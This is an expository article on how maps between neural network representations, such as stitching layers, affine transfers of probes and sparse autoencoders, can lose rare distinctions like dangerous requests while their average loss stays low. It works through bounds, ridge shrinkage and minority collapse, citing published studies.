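# How a low average loss can hide lost rare distinctions in maps between neural representations

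## What is a map between representations, and what does its average loss measure?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Two networks that do the same job equally well usually represent the same sentence or picture differently, because training does not determine which number stands for what.

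A map between representations is a learned function that turns one network's representation into another's, or into a simpler code. Researchers usually judge a map by its average loss, which is its mean error over many examples. Each kind of example therefore counts in proportion to its frequency. A rare kind adds little to the average unless its errors are very large, even if mistakes on it would matter a lot in practice.

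### Representations and the maps between them

For example, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fed 450 short requests to Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its activations at a chosen layer, averaged over the last eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of each request. Each request thus produced 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The set had 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones, and the two kinds deliberately shared alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" counted as safe, and "How can I kill a person?" as unsafe.

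The safe requests form one cloud of points and the unsafe requests another. A linear probe separates such clouds with a flat boundary. It multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request by whether the total is above or below a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind already uses small classifiers on activations to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, its main language model.

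A probe fitted to one model is generally useless in an unrelated model, whose activations follow a different arrangement and may not even have the same length. The usual remedy is an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

$$h_B(x) \approx M\,h_A(x) + b$$

Here $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ are the activations of models A and B for the same input $x$, $M$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b$ is a learned offset. Model A is the source, whose representation goes into the map, and model B is the receiver, which uses the result. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps of this form between three language models from different families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using neutral text with no labels for the concepts they later studied.

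Researchers can use such a map to transfer tools from one model to another. One such tool is a steering vector, a displacement added to a model's activations to push its output toward, for example, truthful answers. Multiplying the vector by $M$ transfers it from A to B. The offset $b$ cancels because it shifts both ends of the displacement equally.

Moving a probe from A to B requires a map in the opposite direction, from B to A. The probe's score in A is $w^\top h_A$, where $w$ is its list of weights, so computing that score in B requires estimating A's activations from B's. If $h_A \approx N h_B + c$, where $N$ and $c$ are the matrix and offset of this reverse map, then the score is roughly $w^\top N h_B$ plus a constant, and the probe's weights in B are $N^\top w$. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker transferred this way achieved 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's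 own probes. That is a good result for common concepts, but it is little evidence about rare ones. The sentiment data, for example, had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

Maps also serve to compare networks. If a very simple map is enough to make one network's activations usable in another, the two plausibly encode similar information. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, and the joined networks made at most about 3 percentage points more errors. (Whether good performance really shows similarity is a matter of dispute.)

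More recently, engineers have begun to use maps to combine networks and save computation. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a system that runs two large vision models side by side and had the models share their early layers. With 14 shared layers and 9 separate ones, the system kept 84% of the second model's benefit while using 40% more resources than a single model. Running both models in full uses 100% more.

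Such maps have a different use in the theory of artificial agents. An agent's ontology is the set of states or entities it uses to model the world, and a goal stated in those terms needs restating if the agent adopts a new ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes building a map from the new states to the old ones and valuing each new state according to what it maps to.

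### Stitching and its two training objectives

Stitching joins the early layers of a source network to the later layers of a receiver network through a small trained map called the stitching layer. Both networks stay frozen while the stitching layer is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares the two standard ways to train this layer.

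Task-loss matching trains the stitching layer to make the joined network do well on a task:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\,\ell\big(g_{>j}(T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input and $f_{\le i}(x)$ is the source's representation of it at layer $i$. The stitching layer $T_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, transforms that representation. The receiver's layers after layer $j$, written $g_{>j}$, turn the result into an answer. The task loss $\ell$ measures how far this answer is from the correct label $y$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $p$.

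Direct matching ignores the task and trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\,\big\lVert T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\rVert\,\Big]$$

The new term, $g_{\le j}(x)$, is the receiver's own representation of $x$ at layer $j$. The double bars mean straight-line distance. No label $y$ appears, so this method works on unlabelled data. Many researchers square the distance, which makes large errors count for more. For an affine stitching layer, the squared version is an ordinary least-squares problem.

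One reason to choose direct matching is that it takes less computation than task-loss matching, which has to pass training signals back through all the receiver's later layers. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) judged that extra computation unnecessary. They trained maps between language models on squared error instead and found that the joined models still predicted text fairly well.

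But a small distance at the joint can grow in later layers. When Mai and colleagues trained the stitching layer between two vision models by direct matching, the average distance at the joint was only on the order of 0.001. By the last layer it was much larger, especially when the joint came early in the network. They attribute this to the frozen layers accumulating and amplifying small mismatches. They therefore trained the stitching layer to match the receiver's final activations, still minimizing an average over images, and this worked better.

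Both standard objectives are expectations over a data distribution, which matters more for rare categories than how the two objectives differ. Nobody has the full distribution, so researchers average over a finite dataset they choose. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, used neutral text, and other researchers use labelled photographs. The chosen data determine how much weight each category has in the average, and a category absent from the data has none.

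Bansal and colleagues turned the first objective into a measure of how well a source's representation serves a receiver. Write $L$ for the average task loss of a whole network, and $g$ for the complete receiver, with its own early layers in place. The stitching penalty is then

$$\min_{T\in\mathcal{S}} \; L(g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}) \;-\; L(g)$$

where $\circ$ means "applied after" and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of stitching layers under consideration. The first term is the lowest loss that any of them can achieve, which researchers approximate by training one. If the loss is the error rate on a test, a penalty of 3 percentage points means that the joined network makes 3 more errors per hundred examples than the original receiver. A penalty of zero or less means that the source's representation is at least as good, for this purpose, as the output of the receiver's own early layers. Since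 the penalty is one average minus another, it does not reveal which examples the extra errors fall on.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ has to stay simple because a powerful enough stitching layer could learn to turn almost any representation into any other, and we could then learn nothing about the source from its success. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of a network with random, untrained weights. The penalty was high, which suggests that their simple stitching layers could not produce a low penalty on their own.

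### Sparse autoencoders

A map need not lead to another network. A sparse autoencoder maps a representation to a reconstruction of itself, by way of a code that people can hope to interpret. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents and are mostly zero. Its decoder then adds up one learned direction for each active latent to produce an approximation $\hat h$:

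$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the activity of the latents, averaged over a large body of text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents for a small Qwen model, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. They measured how much of the variation in the activations each dictionary reproduced, and how much worse the model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Both measures are averages over educational web pages.

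The two kinds of map can work together. Chen and colleagues used affine maps to transfer a sparse autoencoder from a small language model to a larger one. Starting training from the transferred autoencoder reduced the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30–50%. The intermediate code can also be ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a written explanation and another copy rebuilds the activation from that text.

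### One dangerous request in a thousand

Suppose a source model processes requests from the public, and 999 in every thousand are ordinary and one is dangerous. The source represents the two kinds in separate clouds, as in the Llama example. A map carries this representation into a receiver, which then answers or refuses the request.

Categories this rare occur in practice and can be important. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These frequencies lie on either side of one in a thousand, though they describe people at risk rather than people making dangerous requests.

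A distinction is a difference between two categories of input that a representation encodes. The usual evidence for one is a probe that separates the categories on examples outside its training data. However, the representation may not encode quite what the labels name. In a second test, Tsatsos found that the probes flagged 29–42% of benign requests that sounded harmful, so they were responding partly to the appearance of harm. A distinction between states of the world is goal-relevant for an agent if the agent's goal assigns those states different values.

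Collapse is what happens when a map sends two categories to the same place, or nearly the same place, so that what follows cannot tell them apart. For an affine map this has a simple form. If $h_{\text{dan}}$ and $h_{\text{ord}}$ are the source's activations for a dangerous and an ordinary request, the map sends them to points that differ by

$$M\,(h_{\text{dan}} - h_{\text{ord}})$$

If $M$ shrinks this difference to zero, the receiver gets identical activations for the two requests, and no later layer can distinguish them. If $M$ leaves a very small difference, a sensitive enough probe might still detect it, but the receiver's frozen layers may not respond to it. The receiver then treats the dangerous request like an ordinary one.

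To see whether this has happened, one has to look at the two kinds of request separately. A group is a subset of examples, labelled or not, whose loss can be measured on its own. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the data distribution as a mixture of groups and compare two quantities. One is the average loss over the whole mixture. The other is the worst-group loss, the largest of the average losses within each group. With one dangerous request in a thousand, they are

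$$L_{\text{avg}} = 0.999\,L_{\text{ord}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{dan}}, \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max(L_{\text{ord}},\, L_{\text{dan}})$$

where $L_{\text{ord}}$ and $L_{\text{dan}}$ are the average losses on ordinary and dangerous requests.

A model can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on some kinds of input. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The classifier's average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy was only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. The experiment tested a classifier rather than a map between networks, but averaging works the same way for both.

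Small samples make the problem worse. Balogh and Jelasity computed the starting values of their stitching layers from just 100 images, which is reasonable when every category is common. But if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 100 requests will contain no dangerous ones about nine times in ten. The worst-group loss is also only as informative as the choice of groups. If nobody has marked the dangerous requests, they are counted as part of a larger class. When the model performs differently on such an unmarked subset, this is called hidden stratification.

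## How much can a map lose while its average loss stays low?

A map can destroy all information about a rare category while barely raising its average loss. The same is true of classifiers and sparse autoencoders, because they are also usually judged by an average.

### What an average guarantees about one group

Divide the data into groups that do not overlap and that together cover every example. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and has average loss $L_g$, then

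$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

The formula for ordinary and dangerous requests is the case with two groups. Now suppose that no loss can be negative, which is true of squared distances and error rates, and that the average is at most $\varepsilon$. The other groups contribute zero or more, so $p_g L_g$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. Dividing by $p_g$ gives

$$L_g \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p_g}$$

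If the average loss is $\varepsilon$ and a group makes up a fraction $p_g$ of the data, the group's own average loss can be as high as $\varepsilon/p_g$. It reaches this limit when every other group has zero loss, so no tighter limit follows from $\varepsilon$ and $p_g$ alone. The limit is twice the overall average for a group that makes up half the data, and a thousand times the average for a group that makes up one example in a thousand. If the loss is an error rate, which cannot exceed 1, the limit rules out nothing once $\varepsilon$ is as large as $p_g$. For example, if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a classifier with 99.9% accuracy may be wrong about every dangerous request.

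For example, suppose a map has a loss of 0.1 on every request, and a change to the map raises the loss on dangerous requests to 5. The new average is

$$0.999 \times 0.1 + 0.001 \times 5 = 0.1049$$

The loss on dangerous requests has grown fiftyfold, and the average has grown by about 5%.

The same bound appears in research on learning when nobody knows the groups. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, assume only that each group makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the data. They show that the worst average loss on any group of that size is

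$$\min_{\eta}\; \Big\{ \frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(x)-\eta)_+\big] + \eta \Big\}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the expected loss on input $x$, $\eta$ is a threshold, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the simple bound, which is the average loss divided by $\alpha_0$. Other thresholds can give a tighter bound because they use the individual losses. In the example above, the simple bound on the loss for dangerous requests is 104.9, and a threshold of 0.1 lowers it to exactly 5.

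So the weakness lies in reducing the losses to one number, and even a second number can help a lot. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, relate the gap between a group's loss and the average to the variance of the loss across examples:

$$|L_g - L_{\text{avg}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\ell]}{p_g}}$$

If every dangerous request has a loss of 5 and every ordinary one a loss of 0.1, the variance is about 0.024, and this bound limits the loss on dangerous requests to 5.002. Real losses also vary among ordinary requests, which raises the variance and loosens the bound. Khani and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on four datasets about crime, credit and income. They could halve the variance of the loss by penalizing it, with only a small increase in the average loss. So classifiers with similar average losses can distribute their errors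 quite differently.

Any guarantee of this kind weakens as the smallest group gets rarer. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) limits the worst-group loss by allowing for data that differ from the training data. The allowance must be $(1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the data. This is 1 for two equal groups and almost a million when the smallest group makes up one in a thousand examples.

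The stitching penalty gives even less protection than an ordinary average loss, because it is a difference between two losses and can be negative for some groups. Suppose that the original receiver recognizes every dangerous request and the joined network recognizes none. If the joined network also makes one fewer error per thousand ordinary requests, the two changes almost exactly cancel:

$$0.999 \times (-0.001) + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.000001$$

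A map can therefore lose the distinction completely and still have a stitching penalty of practically zero. The bound $\varepsilon/p_g$ does not apply here because it holds only when no group's contribution is negative.

### The most that a lost yes-or-no distinction can cost

For log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, there is a limit that depends only on the category's frequency. A model that assigns probability $q$ to the correct answer has a log loss of $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 1 bit if $q$ is one half and about 10 bits if $q$ is one in a thousand.

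Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split a classifier's average log loss into three parts. Let $X$ be the input, $S$ the probabilities that the classifier computes from it, and $Y$ the correct answer. Let $C$ be the actual frequencies of the answers among inputs that receive the same $S$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log S_Y] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,S)\big] + I(Y;X\mid S) + H(Y\mid X)$$

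The first term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. It is zero for a calibrated classifier, whose answers given with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. The middle term is the information about the answer that is in the input but missing from the score. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even with full use of the input.

The middle term is the one that matters for collapse. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls it the grouping loss, because it measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases that a model gives the same score. Calibration tests cannot detect this loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that adjusting the model's scores afterwards cannot reduce it either, because two cases with the same score will still have the same score after any adjustment.

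The same reasoning applies to a map. Suppose that the source's representation consists of a part $R$, which survives the map, and a yes-or-no distinction $D$, which does not. Suppose also that the receiver is calibrated in a strong sense, so that its probabilities match the actual frequencies given everything in $R$. Losing $D$ then raises its average log loss by $I(Y;D\mid R)$, the information that $D$ would have added about the answer. That cannot be more than all the information in $D$, which is its entropy:

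$$I(Y;D\mid R) \;\le\; H(D) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.001$ the entropy is 0.0114 bits, which is the most the collapse can add to the receiver's average loss per example, whatever the task. Losing a distinction between two equally common categories can add up to 1 bit, about 88 times as much.

In the worst case, the task is to recognize dangerous requests and nothing in $R$ helps. The best the receiver can then do is assign every request a one-in-a-thousand probability of being dangerous. Its loss is about 10 bits on each dangerous request and almost zero on each ordinary one. The receiver can no longer recognize danger at all, but its average loss has risen by only about a hundredth of a bit.

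Losing a distinction raises the average loss even less if the answer depends less strongly on it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of case. The right answer is "yes" 90% of the time for one kind and 10% of the time for the other. A classifier that always gives "yes" a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't distinguish the two kinds at all. Losing the distinction raises the average loss by 0.53 bits per case. If the first kind made up only one case in a thousand, and the classifier always gave the overall frequency of about 10%, the increase would be only 0.0025 bits.

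Log loss has a stronger claim than other losses to measure information. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) examines how much extra information improves predictions under various losses, and requires that processing the information never increase its measured benefit. Log loss is the only loss that meets this requirement in general, apart from a change of scale, and the benefit it measures is exactly mutual information. The small number therefore reflects how little a rare distinction contributes to average uncertainty, rather than an arbitrary choice of the logarithm.

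The limit depends on calibration, which a frozen receiver may lack after stitching. If the receiver gives dangerous requests a probability of one in a million, the loss on each is about 20 bits, but the average loss is still small, at 0.02 bits instead of 0.0114. The collapse would be conspicuous in the average only if the receiver were extremely overconfident. To add a tenth of a bit, it would have to give each dangerous request a probability of around $2^{-100}$.

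### Three ways a loss can miss a collapse

In the cases so far, the loss on the rare group rises sharply, but the group counts for too little to move the average. Anyone who knows which requests are dangerous can solve this problem by measuring their loss separately. (The average also ignores stakes, since it treats an error on a dangerous request as no worse than an equally large error on an ordinary one.)

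Measuring the group separately does not help if the loss does not depend on the distinction. Suppose the receiver's task is to identify the language of each request. Dangerous and ordinary requests in English have the same correct answer, so a map that merges them can achieve a perfect score on both groups. Giving dangerous requests a thousand times more weight would change nothing, because their loss is already zero. Even a distinction that splits the data in half could disappear without raising the loss.

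Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the lost-information term in the decomposition of log loss is zero if and only if the score retains all the information in the input about the label. The score can therefore discard anything irrelevant to the label without increasing this term. Distinctions between subclasses are often lost this way. For instance, if a label covers several kinds of harmful request, a classifier can achieve zero loss without distinguishing between them.

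This problem mainly affects task-loss matching, since direct matching does not use labels. If the receiver's activations differ between two categories, a directly matched map that merges them will get at least one wrong. But if the receiver never separated the categories, direct matching does not penalize the map for losing the difference. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce the source's activations, so its loss depends on every distinction they encode, although a small difference between activations contributes little.

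The remaining possibility is that the data contain no example of the rare category. If examples are drawn independently, the chance that a sample of $n$ misses a category of frequency $p$ is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a sample of 100 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no dangerous ones. The loss measured on such a sample is the same whether or not the map has merged the dangerous and safe categories. Khani and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the largest gap between a group's loss and the average from a finite sample if arbitrarily small groups are given full weight.

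Missing examples can also cause a collapse, as well as hide one. Suppose a map is fitted to 100 requests, each represented by 4,096 numbers. The requests span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, so infinitely many maps fit them perfectly. A common choice is the map with the smallest weights. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that this map puts no weight on directions absent from the data. If dangerous requests differ from ordinary ones only along such a direction, the map merges them completely, and its loss on the sample is still zero.

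The choice of fitting data can matter even when there is plenty of it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps between language models to 12,800 neutral texts, made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. On other neutral texts, the maps reproduced 48–70% of the variance in the receiver's activations. On texts about the concepts under study, which were answers to factual questions and customer reviews, they reproduced only 13–47%. This drop was not visible in the average on neutral text. Yet probes transferred through these maps kept most of their performance, so the overall fit, whether good or poor, does not show whether a particular distinction survived.

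### How a penalized linear map shrinks a rare direction

Squared error is summed over directions as well as averaged over examples, so a direction along which the activations vary a lot can dominate it, just as a common category can.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in language models. A few entries in the activations take enormous values at certain tokens. As a result, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along a single direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the fraction of variance that a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce is

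$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_{\text{dominant}}$ and $U_{\text{rest}}$ are the fractions it fails to reproduce along that direction and everywhere else. This has the same form as the sum over groups, with shares of variance in place of shares of examples. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for the model Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance. But they missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so the overall figure understated that error by a factor of about 890. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error on the rest by about a third in this model, and by less than 5% in the others they tested.

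Their result concerns directions and does not show that any rare category was lost. But a direction whose only role is to mark a rare category has little variance, simply because almost every example has the same value along it. Suppose that two categories lie a distance $\delta$ apart along such a direction, that examples within each category do not differ along it, and that the rarer category has frequency $p$. The variance along the direction is then

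$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

With $\delta = 3$, this is 2.25 if the categories are equally common and only 0.009 if one of them makes up one example in a thousand.

Directions with low variance are vulnerable when the map is fitted by ridge regression, the method Sadeghi and Becker used. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty helps because, as Hastie explains, unpenalized weights can be very inaccurate when data are few or some directions barely vary. Shrinking the weights biases them but often improves predictions on average.

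To see what the penalty does to a rare distinction, suppose that the receiver represents it exactly as the source does, so that an ideal map would copy it unchanged. Suppose also that the direction is uncorrelated with all the others, which allows us to treat it separately. Let $m$ be the weight that the map gives it. A weight of 1 copies the distinction perfectly, and a weight of 0 removes it. Ridge regression chooses $m$ to minimize

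$$(1-m)^2\sigma^2 + \lambda m^2$$

The first term is the average squared error from failing to copy the direction fully, and the second is the penalty, with strength $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}$$

This is the fraction of the original gap that remains. Hastie derives the same factor for each principal component of the data, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. *Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression* (2025) gives it for regressions with many outputs, such as a map between representations.

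With $\delta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the results for different frequencies are:

| Frequency of the rarer category | Fraction of the gap kept | Gap after mapping | Squared error on a case in that category | Added average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 2.87 | 0.004 | 0.0041 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 2.67 | 0.09 | 0.0098 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 1.41 | 2.5 | 0.0249 |
| 0.001 | 8% | 0.25 | 7.6 | 0.0076 |
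| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.03 | 8.8 | 0.0009 |

When one in a thousand cases is rare, the map keeps about 8% of the gap, and the average squared error rises by only 0.0076. Almost all of that error falls on the rare cases, and the map places each of them far from the receiver's own representation of it.

As the distinction disappears, the average error in the last column rises to a peak of $\lambda/4$, or 0.025 here, when $\sigma^2$ equals $\lambda$, and then falls. A map that keeps 89% of the gap between its categories can therefore have a larger average error than one that keeps 8%. Someone who saw only the average errors would then misidentify which map had lost the distinction.

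Ridge regression leaves a gap of 0.25 between the categories, so it does not merge them completely, but the receiver's frozen layers were trained with a gap of 3. A related method, principal component regression, discards low-variance directions and would leave no gap.

Statisticians have observed the same effect in ordinary data. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) examined several regression problems in which some low-variance directions mattered for prediction. In an artificial dataset, where the truth was known, the direction with the twelfth-highest variance mattered most. Both ridge regression and principal component regression shrank its weight nearly to zero.

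Whether this happens to a map between networks depends on details that a report of its average loss may leave out, such as the size of the penalty relative to the amount of data. The calculation above averages the squared error over examples. Hastie, like Sadeghi and Becker, sums it instead, so a fixed penalty matters less as the amount of data grows. With 12,800 examples and a total penalty of 0.1, the map would keep 99.9% of the gap even at a frequency of one in a thousand. The total penalty would have to be 1,280 to reproduce the 8% in the table. Researchers usually choose the penalty by testing several values on further data. Sadeghi and Becker used another 3,200 neutral texts for this, so a category absent from those texts could not affect the choice.

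The map keeps more of a rare distinction if ordinary requests also vary along its direction and the receiver represents this variation in the same way. If the ordinary variation has a variance of 1, the total variance is about 1.009, and the map keeps 91% of every difference along the direction, including the rare one.

Without a penalty, rarity alone does not shrink the gap, because setting $\lambda = 0$ in the formula gives $m = 1$ for any frequency above zero. *Double Descent* (2024) describes the same limit for regression in general. As the penalty approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the least-squares solution with the smallest weights, and the two differ substantially only along directions of low variance.

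If the receiver's representation is an affine function of the source's, an unpenalized and unrestricted affine map will preserve the rare direction, provided that the data include enough rare examples. Noise makes the estimated weight less precise but does not push it towards zero. With 12,800 examples and a noise variance of 1 in the receiver's activations, the estimated weight would typically be within about 0.1 of its correct value, even though only about 13 of the examples would be rare. A low average loss therefore allows a collapse but does not cause it; something else has to favour it, such as a penalty, missing data, or a map with too little capacity to carry every distinction.

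## Why does training drop rare distinctions first?

Researchers have worked out how two of these causes work. A penalty on large weights can make a classifier merge its rare classes, and a shortage of latents can make a sparse autoencoder leave out rare features. In both cases the average loss gives a rare distinction little weight, so dropping it raises the loss least. The evidence comes from classifiers, language models and autoencoders rather than from maps between networks, but the mathematics of the classifier result also applies to some maps.

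### How common classes crowd out rare ones

The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, called a classifier vector. The network scores class $k$ by multiplying its final representation $h$ by the classifier vector $w_k$, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If two classes have the same vector, they always get the same score, so the network cannot distinguish them.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens to these vectors when some classes have many more training examples than others. A whole deep network is too complicated to analyse, so they kept only the last layer. In their Layer-Peeled Model, the representation of each training example can be any list of numbers, as if the earlier layers could produce whatever suited the last one. Training then amounts to solving

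$$\min_{W,H}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell(W h_{k,i},\, y_k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\lVert w_k\rVert^2 \le E_W, \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i}\lVert h_{k,i}\rVert^2 \le E_H$$

There are $K$ classes, class $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ examples, and $\ell$ is the log loss. $E_W$ caps the average squared length of the classifier vectors, and $E_H$ caps that of the representations. These caps stand in for weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Without them, the network could keep lowering its loss just by making every vector longer.

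With the lengths capped and all classes equally common, the best arrangement of the vectors is symmetrical. Every example of a class has the same representation, which points the same way as the class's vector. The classes are as far apart as possible, and the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes, that angle is about 96 degrees. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse because the examples within each class collapse to a point.

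Suppose that $K_A$ majority classes have $n_A$ examples each and $K_B$ minority classes have only $n_B$ each, so the imbalance ratio is $R = n_A/n_B$. Every class counts equally toward the caps, but its weight in the loss is proportional to its number of examples. Lengthening a minority class's representations therefore uses as much of the allowance as lengthening a majority class's, but helps only $1/R$ as many examples.

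Majority examples also gain nothing from differences among the minority vectors. The loss on a majority example depends on those vectors only through the sum of $e^{w_j\cdot h}$ over the minority classes, which should be as small as possible. Replacing each minority vector with their average, $\bar w$, never increases this sum, because the exponential curve bends upwards:

$$\sum_{j\in B} e^{w_j\cdot h} \;\ge\; K_B\, e^{\bar w\cdot h}$$

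Averaging the minority vectors also never increases the total squared length of all the vectors, and usually frees some of it for the majority classes. So keeping the minority vectors apart reduces the loss only on minority examples, whose share of the total loss shrinks as $R$ grows. Averaging also lets the majority vectors spread further apart. Seven vectors of equal length, with no others present, can all be nearly 100 degrees from each other.

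### A limit and a threshold

Fang and colleagues proved that the differences between minority vectors shrink to zero as the ratio $R$ goes to infinity, if the numbers of classes stay fixed. The proof alone would allow the vectors to remain slightly different at every finite $R$. But in their numerical solutions of the model, the angle between the vectors narrowed steadily as $R$ increased, until the vectors merged completely at a finite $R$. The researchers named this merging Minority Collapse and left the proof for finite $R$ as an open question.

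Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, supplied a proof for a closely related model. It has penalties on the squared lengths, with strengths $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$, in place of the caps. Writing $\lambda_Z = \sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$, they showed that the predictions for all the minority classes become identical once

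$$N\lambda_Z > \sqrt{n_B}$$

Separating the minority classes lowers the average loss but raises the penalty, and the threshold depends on which changes faster. Starting from merged predictions, the loss falls by at most $\sqrt{n_B}/N$ per unit of separation, while the penalty rises by $\lambda_Z$. If the penalty rises faster than the loss falls, the best amount of separation is exactly zero.

Minority classes can merge even when the imbalance is small. With $\lambda_Z = 0.005$, five minority classes of 100 examples each, and five majority classes, the threshold is $N = 2{,}000$, or 300 examples per majority class, a ratio of only 3. Hong and Ling trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that the minority classes merged about where the formula predicted. Merging all ten classes took a stronger penalty, but not as strong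 as the theory predicted.

More data can undo the effect. If the dataset grows while the imbalance ratio stays fixed and $N\lambda_Z$ stays constant at a value below the threshold, the classes return to even spacing. The remaining distortion is proportional to $1/\log N$, so the return is slow.

A map between representations can have the same kind of threshold. Suppose that the map is a product of two matrices, and that training penalizes the squared weights of both with strength $\lambda/2$. The combined effect is a penalty on how strongly the map carries each direction, rather than on the square of that strength. Under the assumptions of the earlier ridge example, the weight $m$ on the rare direction now minimizes

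$$(1-m)^2\sigma^2 + \lambda\lvert m\rvert, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \max\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

With the same gap of 3 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the map keeps 98% of the distinction between two equally common categories, but 44% if one category makes up one in a hundred examples. If that category makes up fewer than about one in 180, the map keeps none of the distinction, whereas ridge regression always keeps some of it.

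### What happened in trained networks

Fang and colleagues tested their prediction on real VGG and ResNet networks, using CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing that also has ten classes. Three, five or seven of the classes kept all their training pictures (5,000 each in CIFAR-10 and 6,000 in FashionMNIST), and the rest kept only a random sample. As $R$ increased, the angles between the minority classifier vectors fell to zero, and their lengths became almost equal. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the simplified model accurately predicted the ratio at which this happened. Stronger weight decay made it happen at a lower ratio.

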